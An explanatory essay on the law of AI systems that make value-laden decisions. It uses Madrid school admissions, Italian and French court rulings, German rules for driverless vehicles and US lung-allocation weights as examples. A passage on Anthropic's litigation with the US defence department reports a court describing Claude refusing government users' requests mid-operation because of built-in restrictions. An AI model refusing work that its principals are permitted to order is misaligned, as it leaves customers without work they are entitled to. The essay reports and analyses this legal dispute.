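# How law treats AI systems that make value-laden decisions

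## What is a value-aware decision system?

Researchers in value-aware AI try to build systems that explicitly represent human values, such as fairness, autonomy or equality, and choose according to them. The field grew out of work on the value-alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems behave in line with what people value. Most AI systems have no explicit representation of values. A credit-scoring model may treat people more or less fairly, but it contains no definition of fairness that anyone could inspect. In a value-aware system, somebody has written that definition down or an algorithm has estimated it, so a lawyer can ask who chose it and whether the choice was lawful. Researchers in the field have begun to ask legal questions too, and the call for papers of VALE 2026, the fourth edition of the field's workshop series, lists "legal questions in value awareness and engineering"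 among its topics.

Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, defines a value-aware system as one that can identify and understand a human value system, abide by it, and explain its own and others' behaviour in terms of it. A value system here is a set of values, with the meaning and relative importance of each. "Understand" means only that the system has a formal model of those values that a program can compute with. The definition covers systems that make decisions and systems that only advise, such as a tool that shows doctors which values a possible treatment would promote and leaves the choice to them. Osman describes working methods for identifying, understanding and abiding by a value system but concedes that value-based explanation "remains underdeveloped", so a system described as value-aware may well meet only part of the definition.

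### Places at a Madrid school

When a publicly funded school in the Madrid region has more applicants than places, the applicants compete on points. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure to test a program that reasons with legal rules. The admissions procedure makes a good running example because the values in it are easy to see.

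Article 84 of Spain's Organic Law on Education, in the consolidated text of the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2006), the state gazette, sets the national framework for school admissions. It names siblings at the school, proximity, and income per head as priority criteria. It also lists further circumstances, which Arias and colleagues call complementary criteria. Except for proximity, no listed criterion may supply more than 30% of the maximum score. The regions set the actual points, and Madrid's for 2026/27, up to the end of compulsory secondary school, appear in Boletín Oficial de la Comunidad de Madrid's *Baremo de solicitudes para el proceso de admisión de alumnos* (2025).

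| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Siblings at the school (priority) | 15 for one, 30 for two or more |
| Home or parent's workplace (priority) | 12 in the school's municipality, 8 elsewhere in the region; 1 extra for the same district within Madrid city |
| Income (priority) | 12 if a parent receives a minimum-income benefit |
| Parent works at the school | 10 |
| Large family | 10 or 11, by legal category |
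| Multiple birth, single-parent family, foster care | 3 each |
| Disability of the pupil, a parent or a sibling | 7 |
| Victim of gender violence or terrorism | 2 |
| Pupil, parent or sibling once attended the school | 4 |
| Another circumstance, which the school chooses | 3 |

The maximums add up to 100, or 101 inside the capital, so two siblings at the school bring a family up to the 30% cap. A school controls only the last row. Its council or owner picks the circumstance, which must be objective and public and may repeat a criterion already in the table. Lawyers call this kind of power discretion, which means a legal power to choose between lawful options.

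*Resolución de 26 de noviembre de 2025* (Boletín Oficial de la Comunidad de Madrid, 2025) sets out how the region allocates school places for the year. A family lists up to six schools in order of preference. The first-choice school scores the criteria that are the same for every school, such as family size, and each school on the list scores the criteria that depend on the school, such as siblings at the school. Families can check and contest the provisional scores. Raíces, the software shared by all these schools and the education authority, then allocates the places from the final scores.

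The region sets places aside for pupils with special educational needs or a social disadvantage. Among the other applicants, pupils from schools formally attached to the one they apply for come first. Within each group, those who made the school their first choice come before those who did not. Points then determine the order within these divisions. A tie goes to whoever scored higher on siblings, then on proximity, and so on down the table. If applicants are still tied, a public lottery decides.

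Raíces itself is ordinary administrative software that sorts and assigns. People put the values in the table, and nothing in the published procedure has the software represent equality or freedom of choice as such, so it falls outside Osman's definition.

Value weights are the numbers that fix how much each value counts in a decision, and changing them can change the outcome. Suppose two children apply for the last place at a school. Applicant A has a sibling there and lives nearby. Applicant B has neither advantage but comes from a low-income family. If a sibling earns 10 points, proximity 8 and low income 2, A wins by 18 points to 2. If the points are instead 5, 4 and 12, B wins by 12 points to 9. The facts about the children are the same in both cases, and both sums are correct.

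Neither invented set could be a complete points table in Spain, because each gives half the total or more to one criterion other than proximity. But changing the points in the real table can also change who wins. If the school is in a town outside the capital, and B's family lives in another municipality of the region and receives a minimum-income benefit, A wins by 27 points to 20. If the income points are then raised from 12 to 20, still well within the 30% cap, B wins by 28 to 27.

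The headline numbers can also mislead. A family living in the school's own town gets 12 points, but one living anywhere else in the region gets 8, so living in the town brings an advantage of only 4. Having one sibling brings 15. According to MiraCorredor's *El plazo de presentación de solicitudes de admisión de alumnos*, a local news report, the regional government says it favours siblings to promote freedom of choice in education, although the national law puts proximity first.

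### From a word to something a program can check

A program cannot compute with abstract words like "freedom of choice" and "equality". Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, propose to break each one down in a value taxonomy. The abstract word is at the top. Below it are narrower readings of the word, on as many levels as the designers need, and at the bottom are properties, which are statements about the world that a program can test. Formally, a taxonomy is a triple V = (N, E, I), where N is the set of nodes, E is the set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones, and I is a function that gives nodes a number for their importance. The arrows cannot form a cycle, but a node may have several parents, so "equal treatment" can be a more specific form of both equality and social justice. A parent's importance must be some average of its children's,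 so nobody can rate fairness as vital and every concrete form of it as trivial.

Equality, for example, can be read more narrowly as equality of income, which a program could check by testing whether the Gini index stays below some figure. (The index runs from 0, when everybody has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it.) Another reading is equality between women and men, which a program might check through the pay gap. Osman points out that there are many formulas for income inequality alone, including the Palma ratio and the Theil index. These formulas can rank the same two societies differently, so whoever picks one decides part of what equality means.

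The Madrid table contains such a choice. Article 84 refers to income per head, but the table reduces this to whether a parent receives one of two minimum-income benefits. A family just above the threshold therefore gets zero, the same as a rich family.

Osman and d'Inverno encountered the problem with uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For an association of single parents in Barcelona, fairness meant balanced give and take, so members should not keep asking for help without ever offering any. That definition was wrong for a community that supports older people, who had to be free to ask without giving anything back. Fairness there meant spreading the work evenly among the volunteers. Even under the single parents' definition, it matters how the app measures giving. If it counts only the occasions on which a member actually helped, someone who volunteers every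 week but is never picked will look like a freeloader.

### Where the meanings and weights come from

The Madrid authorities wrote their values by hand. A parent or a judge can read hand-written values, which is a large legal advantage, but they are easy to get wrong. For example, Osman and d'Inverno's printed formula for balanced give and take holds when a member makes more requests than offers, the reverse of what their text describes. A program that ran the formula as printed would reward the people the single parents wanted to restrain.

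The alternative is to learn values from behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starting from a list of value labels. Their algorithms use demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of behaviours to infer how well actions serve each value and how much weight each agent gives it. The researchers tried this in two simulations, of firefighting and of route choice on a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

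The known difficulty is that many reward functions, the numerical scores such an algorithm uses to explain conduct, fit the same conduct equally well. In the invented case, suppose the algorithm has only the information that applicants like A score 18 and applicants like B score 2. Weights of 10 for a sibling and 8 for proximity fit, and so do weights of 2 and 16. If pupils with siblings at the school always live nearby, no number of past decisions will show which weights are right, and the first applicant with a sibling and a distant home will get a score based on a guess.

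A project with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona combines the two methods. It takes its values from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy (respect for the patient's own decisions) and justice (a fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs). Osman and d'Inverno report that three doctors at the hospital ranked justice first, followed by non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. The project plans to learn what each value means from data. Osman describes a collection of patient cases, each recording an action and the patient's condition before and after it. Doctors mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each value. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for the formulas that best match these marks by varying candidates and keeping the better ones. According to Osman, the doctors' work is still under way, and it is an open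 question whether they agree closely enough for one formula to fit.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often get their values from a document that describes in ordinary language how the model should behave. The developer writes the document and trains the model towards it, as Anthropic has done with its constitution for Claude and OpenAI with its Model Spec. Anyone can read the document, just as anyone can read Madrid's points table. But the effect of the training is spread over billions of learned numbers, so nobody can look up how much weight the model gives privacy against honesty, and one has to test the model to find out. Developers also train models on human ratings of the models' answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that rewards learned from such feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values.

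### Values, norms and legal norms

A norm is a rule that permits, requires or forbids conduct. For example, a uHelp community could promote the value of fairness by adopting the norm "members who have never offered help may not ask for it". A legal norm is a norm with the force of law, such as the third paragraph of Article 84, which forbids discrimination in school admissions on grounds that include ethnic origin, sex, religion and disability. Researchers in the field often judge norms by values, and have formulas for how far a rule promotes a given value, but a high score does not make the rule lawful.

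Arias and colleagues included such a case in their test of the Madrid rules. A fictional school uses its discretion to favour pupils of one ethnic group. The program's written justification records that the criterion promotes diversity, and so follows the purpose of the procedure, but is illegal because it discriminates by race. The pupil who relied on it gets no place. The program accepts a similar criterion for foreign pupils. A system that checked only whether a criterion promotes diversity would have accepted both.

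A decision can just as easily obey the law and serve a value badly. According to Arias and colleagues, a school may lawfully give an applicant points because a parent attended the school. Suppose a school gives its own three points for this, on top of the four in the regional table. The connection is then worth seven points, as much as a disability. A family that has just moved to Madrid will rarely have this connection, so a system built to promote equal access would recommend that the school use a different criterion.

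One reason for the gap is that legal prohibitions often concern the act itself, whatever good comes of it. A value taxonomy can represent this, since Osman and d'Inverno let a property describe an action, such as lying, as well as an outcome. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that most work on value awareness judges actions by their results. Adding up results does not produce a flat prohibition, so someone has to add it separately.

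### Law that binds people and law that a system applies

Law can govern the people who build and use these systems, and it can also supply the rules a system is designed to follow. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its AI Act do the first, placing duties on companies and public bodies whatever rules the software runs on. *Value awareness and process automation* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023), a short account of work in progress, deals with both kinds of law. It cites the data protection regulation and the AI Act, then still a proposal, as reasons why automated reasoners must justify their conclusions. It also uses the school-admission rules of Madrid and of Ceuta and Melilla, which weigh equality, fairness and non-segregation differently, as material for the program to model.

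The same legal provision can bind the people who use a system and also be a rule inside it. The ban on ethnic discrimination binds a Madrid school council whether or not it uses a computer. In the program of Arias and colleagues, the ban is also a line of code that removes a criterion. If a programmer forgets that line, the school that relies on the output breaches the ban, not the program, which has no legal duties. Even if the program applied every admission rule correctly, the education authority would still have its own duties to the families whose data it processes. The same holds for legal alignment, the attempt to design AI systems, including language models, that themselves follow the law. Even if a model never broke a rule, the company that runs it would still have to meet its own obligations.

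## Who has the legal authority to choose the values?

A public authority may choose values only where the law empowers it to, whereas a private company may choose any values the law does not forbid. A company can therefore decide how much weight its own product gives to a value, while a contractor building software for a ministry would have no right to make that decision for the ministry.

### How much choice the law leaves an authority

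A city council must check an application for a building licence against the planning rules and grant the licence if the application complies. It cannot refuse because it dislikes the project. Arias and colleagues, who use Spanish law as their example, call this a regulated act. Such decisions can still be difficult, because officials have to interpret the rules before applying them. Where the law does leave an authority a choice, the kind of choice determines how closely a judge may review it.

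| Kind of decision | Example | What a judge may review |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated act | A building licence | Whether the authority applied the law correctly |
| Administrative discretion | A school's own admission points | Everything except the choice among lawful options |
| Technical discretion, a subtype in which expert knowledge limits the options | An exam mark, or a finding that a building is a ruin | Also technical errors; an expert panel's decision stands unless the error is serious and manifest |
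| Political discretion | A government's decision to link two cities by rail | Compliance with the law, human rights above all |

The law limits even administrative discretion. It always specifies which body decides, what procedure it must follow and what purpose it must pursue. A judge can check whether the authority met these requirements, whether the facts behind the decision are true, whether the authority applied vague legal concepts correctly, and whether it respected general principles such as equality and proportionality (roughly, that a measure must not go further than its aim requires). If the decision passes these checks, the judge cannot ask why the authority chose option A over B or C, because all three are equally valid in law and the judge has no legal standard for preferring one.

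If a Madrid school gives the three points it awards at its discretion to the children of former pupils, and a family that has just moved to the city challenges this in court, the judge can check several things. These include whether the school's council or owner chose the criterion, rather than the secretary, whether the school made it public, whether it fits the purpose of the admission rules, and whether the winning child's mother attended the school. If the school passes these checks, the family loses, even if the judge would rather have given the points for disability. Arias and colleagues would also let a school favour a child whose mother is a victim of gender-based violence and lives nearby, but they would not let it favour a religion, a gender or a high IQ. Those criteria are outside the lawful options, so a judge who strikes them down does not interfere with the school's discretion.

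The line between reviewing whether a criterion is lawful and judging whether it was a good choice is not sharp. A judge who asks whether a criterion is proportionate has to consider how much good it does and whom it disadvantages, which is close to judging the choice itself.

### When a programmer sets the weight

Arias and colleagues imagine a procedure for allocating places in public homes for the elderly. Rules on income and health fix 90% of the points, and a team of professionals awards the other 10% by criteria it agrees on. The team could buy a program to award that last 10%, with six points for applicants who live alone and up to four for time on the waiting list. If the members discussed and adopted these figures, they have used their discretion in advance. But if nobody on the team looked at the vendor's default figures, a programmer has made the rule.

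Weights set by a programmer are a legal problem even if the figures are sensible. The programmer had no power to make the rule, and applicants could not have known about it because nobody published it. A judge who wants to check whether the weights serve the purpose of the procedure will find no reasons from anyone entitled to give them. If the vendor sells the same program to two hundred homes, its defaults become something like a national regulation, although the law gave each team its own share of the points so that teams could differ.

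Some of these choices are easy to overlook. According to Arias and colleagues, Madrid's admission rules measure proximity by educational district except in cases of "force majeure", which the rules do not list. A programmer who leaves out this exception has decided that no event, such as a flood or fire, will ever qualify.

When an algorithm learns weights from past decisions, there may be no official or programmer who chose their values. If several sets of weights fit those decisions equally well, the algorithm may return any one of them for a technical reason, such as where its search began.

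Spain's Law 40/2015, which governs how public bodies operate, prohibits them from renouncing powers the law has given them. Article 41 requires an authority that automates its decisions to name in advance who is responsible for the specifications, programming and supervision, and who answers if somebody challenges the result. Whoever is named is formally responsible, but may never have looked at the system's weights.

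### What courts in Italy and France have decided

In 2015 the Italian education ministry hired tens of thousands of teachers under a national recruitment plan and used software to assign many of them to posts. The software sent some to distant provinces against their stated preferences while giving lower-ranked colleagues posts nearer home, and nobody could explain these assignments to the teachers affected.

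The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in April 2019, in judgment 2270/2019. It did not object to automating large, standardised procedures. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which people write and the machine only applies, so the algorithm is subject to the same principles as other administrative rules, including publicity, reasonableness and proportionality. The court held that an authority cannot hand its discretion over to software. The authority must exercise that discretion when it designs the tool, by weighing the competing interests, and a judge must be able to review what it did. Nobody could work out how this algorithm had distributed the posts, and the court held that this alone made the procedure unlawful.

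In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a statute, not yet in force, that allowed authorities to take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The senators who challenged it argued that the executive would be giving up its power to make rules, especially if the algorithms could learn. The Council upheld the statute because the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined beforehand. But it held that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The authority must also understand the system well enough to explain it to the person affected.

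Both rulings require the competent authority to choose the values at the design stage. A hand-written table of weights can easily meet that requirement if the right body adopted it. Values learned from behaviour, like those in the experiments of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, could meet it if officials froze, examined and approved the learned weights after each round of training. Neither ruling explains how thorough the approval must be, which matters because an official who can approve twelve weights with some understanding could hardly do the same for a few billion.

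### Whether an authority may automate its discretion

According to Arias and colleagues, most Spanish legal scholars reject full automation of discretionary powers, at least "for the moment", and some other legal systems do not allow it at all. The usual reason is that the law grants discretion so that an official will consider the case at hand, including features that no rule-maker foresaw. A program cannot do that if its answer was fixed before the case arose. Germany has enacted the same limit in Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which permits a fully automated decision only if a legal provision authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

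The contrary view relies first on the text of the Spanish statute, since Article 41 regulates automated decisions without excluding discretionary ones. Authorities also routinely bind themselves in advance by issuing guidelines on how officials should use their discretion, and a program can be seen as a very strict guideline. The Italian Council of State took this view in December 2019. In judgment 8472/2019, another dispute over teachers, it found no reason in principle to limit algorithms to regulated acts, provided that the decision remains attributable to the authority and a person can check and overrule it.

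Much depends on what the discretion is for. A Madrid school uses its discretion when it picks a criterion and announces it. After that, adding three points to the applications that meet the criterion requires no further judgment, and a program can do it as well as a secretary. A social worker who decides whether a child can safely stay at home has a different kind of discretion, because the law requires a judgment about that particular family. A formula adopted in advance would remove that judgment. The majority view is persuasive for the social worker but seems too strict for the school.

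Arias and colleagues propose that their program check the regulated part of a decision by itself. For the discretionary part, it would list the lawful options with a justification for each, and the competent body would choose. This keeps the choice with the people who have the power to make it, so long as they do not simply accept whichever option appears first.

### Private developers

No statute authorizes Anthropic or OpenAI to decide how a chatbot should weigh privacy against honesty, and neither company needs one. A judge can review only whether the company broke a law that applies to it, such as a ban on discrimination, not whether it had the authority to decide or pursued the right public purpose. Legally, Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are therefore closer to a newspaper's editorial policy than to Madrid's points table.

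Many scholars find this unsatisfactory, because such a document can affect more people than most ministries' regulations do. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object that the principles for a constitution or model specification are often chosen opaquely and without enough public input or scrutiny. They contrast this with legislation, which in a democracy ideally comes from a transparent procedure that the community accepts as legitimate. They propose legal alignment, though they regard law as a lower bound and expect other sources of values to supplement it.

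The developers can answer that they publish these documents, so anyone can criticise them, and that they have begun to consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained a test model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people in several countries and changed some passages of its Model Spec in response. Kolt and colleagues call such exercises noteworthy efforts to widen participation, but doubt that developers will necessarily adopt them on a large scale. Being consulted is also different in kind from having a vote, because the company picks the participants and the questions and can ignore the answers.

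Developers can also argue that some of these choices depend on technical knowledge that only they have. Whether a model is reliable enough for a task is partly a question of fact, and the people who trained and tested it may know best. Arias and colleagues would recognise this as something like technical discretion, although courts are not in a position to correct a developer's manifest errors as they would an examination board's.

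### When a published value becomes a legal duty

A usage policy, the list of things that customers may not do with a model, binds customers because they agree to it when they sign up. Reading a constitution or model specification does not give a customer a right to the behaviour it describes, but the customer does gain that right if the contract incorporates the document or repeats a specific promise from it. A hospital that cares how a model treats patient autonomy would be wise to put the behaviour it wants in the contract, with a test that both sides can run.

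The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires a digital service to have the qualities that a consumer can reasonably expect, and the provider's public statements help determine what is reasonable. A developer that advertises a chatbot as politically neutral may therefore owe its paying users a neutral chatbot, even if the contract doesn't mention neutrality.

Even without a contract, a published commitment can make a company liable for deception. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers if it says it is bound by a code of conduct but breaks a commitment in it that is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach is likely to affect what an average consumer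 decides to buy. It is unclear whether a model's constitution counts as a code of conduct, because the directive uses the term for rules about how traders behave, and a constitution mostly describes how a model should behave.

The distinction between firm and aspirational commitments is still useful. "We want the model to care about people's privacy" is an aspiration, and a few indiscreet answers do not make it a lie. "The model never reveals one user's conversations to another" is a testable factual claim. The clearest case of deception would be a company publishing one set of values and secretly training its model on another, for example to favour its advertisers' products.

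### Anthropic and the US defence department

In 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make an AI developer give up its limits. The department was a customer with unusual powers, and two American courts have since reached opposite conclusions about what it did.

According to the Northern District of California's 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. Despite the limits, the department granted the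 company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called the concerns understandable but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 27 February 2026. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

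Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the first course. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The department relied on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor, but objected to the additional penalties. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no back door into deployed systems. The government's remaining argument was that the department could not trust the company, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through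 the press". The court held that the penalties were retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a hearing before the government acted. It also found that the designation broke the statute. The department's conduct counted against it, because it had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling the company a threat, and it kept negotiating afterwards.

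On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in the other case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found ample support for the view that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation abroad. The majority rejected the due-process claim because the department had promptly notified the company and then let it respond.

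On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had kept giving it work, acting against it only when it refused a contract term. This is good evidence that the refusal caused the break, but weaker evidence about why the government went so far beyond ending the contract, the question that mattered most to the court in California.

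The statutes differ too. The one in the California case refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The one in Washington covers "any person" who may sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. If "manipulate" is read in light of "sabotage", it does not obviously fit a company that openly states its limits and offers to help the customer switch to a competitor. If it has its ordinary broad meaning, it covers a developer that might retrain its model to refuse certain tasks. The majority adopted the broad reading. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the action. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words show which threats it had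 in mind.

Under the majority's reasoning, the more successfully a developer gives a model values of its own, the more easily a government customer can call the model a risk. The restrictions the majority describes include Claude's constitution, which the developer uses to train the model to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. A customer can break a limit in a usage policy and argue about the contract later, but a model may refuse in the middle of an operation because of a value it was trained to hold.

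Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove the limits it places on its model, and both accept that the department may decline to buy a model that has them. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, a court would have had to decide whether the government could force Anthropic to remove the limits. The litigation concerns how much pressure the government may apply short of that. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, argues that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic replies, in the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of bad motive.

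The Washington ruling allows the department to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

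## What happens when the law itself sets the values?

Legislators and regulators sometimes make the value choice themselves, and officials or developers only carry it out. They can rank the values, give them numbers, list what a model may not write, or specify a kind of person whose conduct the machine must match. Germany ranks values in a rule for driverless vehicles that is a few lines long.

### Germany: human life first

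In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. In its June 2017 report, the commission put human life above animals and property. For unavoidable accidents, it rejected any distinction by personal features such as age or sex. It also rejected setting victims off against one another, although it thought that programming vehicles to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. It added that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them. The commission doubted that anyone could standardise in advance how to decide a true dilemma between one life and another.

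Parliament enacted part of this in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, as amended to May 2026) covers vehicles that drive themselves within an approved area. These vehicles must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering human lives, it may not give some more weight than others because of personal characteristics. The Act does not include the commission's sentences about setting off victims against one another, the number of injured, or uninvolved people.

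Suppose a shuttle with three passengers rounds a bend and a child is in the road, too close for the shuttle to stop. The software estimates a 30% risk of killing the child if the shuttle brakes in its lane. Steering into a wall carries a 5% risk of death for each passenger, and steering onto the pavement carries a 10% risk of death for each of two elderly people at a bus stop. These figures are invented. Every option endangers somebody's life, so the priority of life over property does not determine which one to choose.

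A system that minimises expected deaths picks the wall, at 0.15, over the pavement, at 0.20, and the child, at 0.30. This involves adding up risks across different people, and Section 1e does not settle whether the system may do that. The duty to reduce damage suggests that it may. The commission's objection to setting off victims against one another suggests that it may not, but Parliament did not enact that objection.

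Age makes this harder. The 10% figure is high because old people are more likely to die when a vehicle hits them, and for younger adults it might be 5%. If the engineers read the ban on personal characteristics as a ban on using age at all, the software will put the pavement at 0.10, and the shuttle will drive towards the bus stop. A rule that stops engineers from valuing the old less would then put the old in more danger. It seems more sensible to read Section 1e as forbidding different values for different lives while allowing accurate estimates of who will get hurt. But the text does not make that distinction, and software that uses age in its estimates will sometimes steer towards a younger person because that person is young.

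Some lawyers doubt that the state may allow such calculations at all. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been using the innocent people on board as mere objects to save others. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2020) discusses a related objection, that permitting algorithms to decide over life and death could amount to approving the unequal worth of human lives. The usual reply is that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in the shuttle and who will be at the bus stop, so a rule that lowers the total risk lowers everyone's risk. This holds for people who are in each place about equally often, but someone who waits at bus stops and never rides in a driverless shuttle benefits less.

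The Act does not rank the values that come below human life. In *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2025), Astrid Rakow and colleagues describe a car that can hit a dog, swerve towards an oncoming car that may make room, or hit a roadside barrier. They propose that designers specify which values take precedence in which circumstances, and when the car should hand the decision to a passenger or fleet manager. German law requires a similar handover in less urgent cases. If a vehicle could continue its journey only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop somewhere safe and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor. However, a supervisor cannot help in the last half-second before a collision.

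Compliance depends heavily on the manufacturer, which must assess the risks, show the Federal Motor Transport Authority how it did so, and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets Section 1e. The authority grants an operating permit if the manufacturer has made this declaration and the vehicle meets the technical requirements. An EU type approval can replace the permit. The vehicle's keeper must store data on accidents and near misses, including speed, position, acceleration and which safety systems were activated. The list does not expressly include the people and objects the software recognised or the options it rejected. An investigator could therefore establish that the shuttle mounted the pavement but be unable to show how its software had weighed the safety of the people there.

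### United States: points for a donated lung

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a national network that matches donated organs with patients. A federal regulation known as the Final Rule requires allocation to rest on sound medical judgment, make the best use of donated organs, avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, promote patients' access to transplants and place organs efficiently. A patient's place of residence may count only as far as these aims require. The regulation does not fix how much each aim counts, so the OPTN has to decide.

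According to OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, the network used to sort patients waiting for lungs into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital, and then rank them by medical score within each group. A very sick patient just beyond that distance could rank below a healthier one just within it. OPTN (2019) proposed replacing these boundaries with a single score that weighs the aims of the Final Rule against one another, and OPTN (2021) developed the score for lungs, the first organ to change. The score came into use in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026) lists the original weights and the revised ones that now apply.

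| Component | What earns points | Original weight (%) | Revised weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Low expected survival over a year on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Survival | High expected survival over five years after transplant | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Biological disadvantage | Blood type, antibodies or height that make a suitable donor hard to find | 15 | 14.1666 |
| Patient access | Being under 18, or having once donated an organ | 25 | 23.6111 |
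| Placement efficiency | Short distance between donor and transplant hospitals | 10 | 15 |

The public had a part in setting the original weights. OPTN (2020) asked members of the transplant community to compare the aims two at a time, such as urgency against survival after transplant, and broke down the answers by demographic group. The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns such comparisons into weights. Somebody who thinks urgency and survival are equally important, and each three times as important as efficiency, in effect gives them weights of three sevenths, three sevenths and one seventh. According to Valapour and colleagues, several rounds of preference analysis produced weights of 15% for biology and 20% for patient access. The final weight for patient access was 25%. Before it settled the weights for urgency, survival and efficiency, the network's lung committee wanted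 to know how different weights would affect patients.

Two hypothetical adults compete for the same lungs and score equally on survival and biology. One is very ill and far away, and gets 50% of the available urgency points and 30% of the efficiency points. The other is less ill and close by, and gets 20% of the urgency points and 90% of the efficiency points. (These percentages are also invented.) Under the original weights, the sicker patient leads by 7.5 points on urgency and trails by 6 on efficiency, so that patient gets the lungs. Under the revised weights, the lead is about 7.1 points and the deficit is 9, so the lungs go to the patient nearby. The revision also changed how distance converts into points, which this calculation leaves out.

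The network changed the weights because organisations that place organs had been offering lungs to patients who were not next on the list. In October 2025 the responsible federal agency linked a rise in this practice to the 2023 score. The argument was that shorter journeys would make lungs easier to place, which would make it easier to keep to the list. According to the minutes in OPTN (2025), the Board voted 30 to 2 on 20 November 2025, as an emergency measure, to raise the weight on efficiency to 15% and reduce the other weights in proportion.

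According to its minutes, the lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with the change, because out-of-sequence offers were already falling towards their earlier level. But it also voted, by nine to none with three abstentions, that setting efficiency at 15% with a new distance scale was the most responsible option if the Board insisted on acting. Critics of the change often overstate this position as unanimous opposition. The committee's hurried modelling found more deaths on the waiting list once efficiency went above 15%. The recommended combination avoided most of the harm to children and to patients with blood type O, but short patients remained vulnerable.

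The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, according to a comment on the OPTN proposal, and the public could respond only afterwards. The doctors who direct the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital wrote to the OPTN that the change would hurt older patients with scarred lungs, who often depend on distant donors. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, argued that the Board was giving up equity to solve a logistical problem, and that a measure that took six months to implement could not have been an emergency. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, has joined the international society of heart and lung transplant specialists in campaigning against the change.

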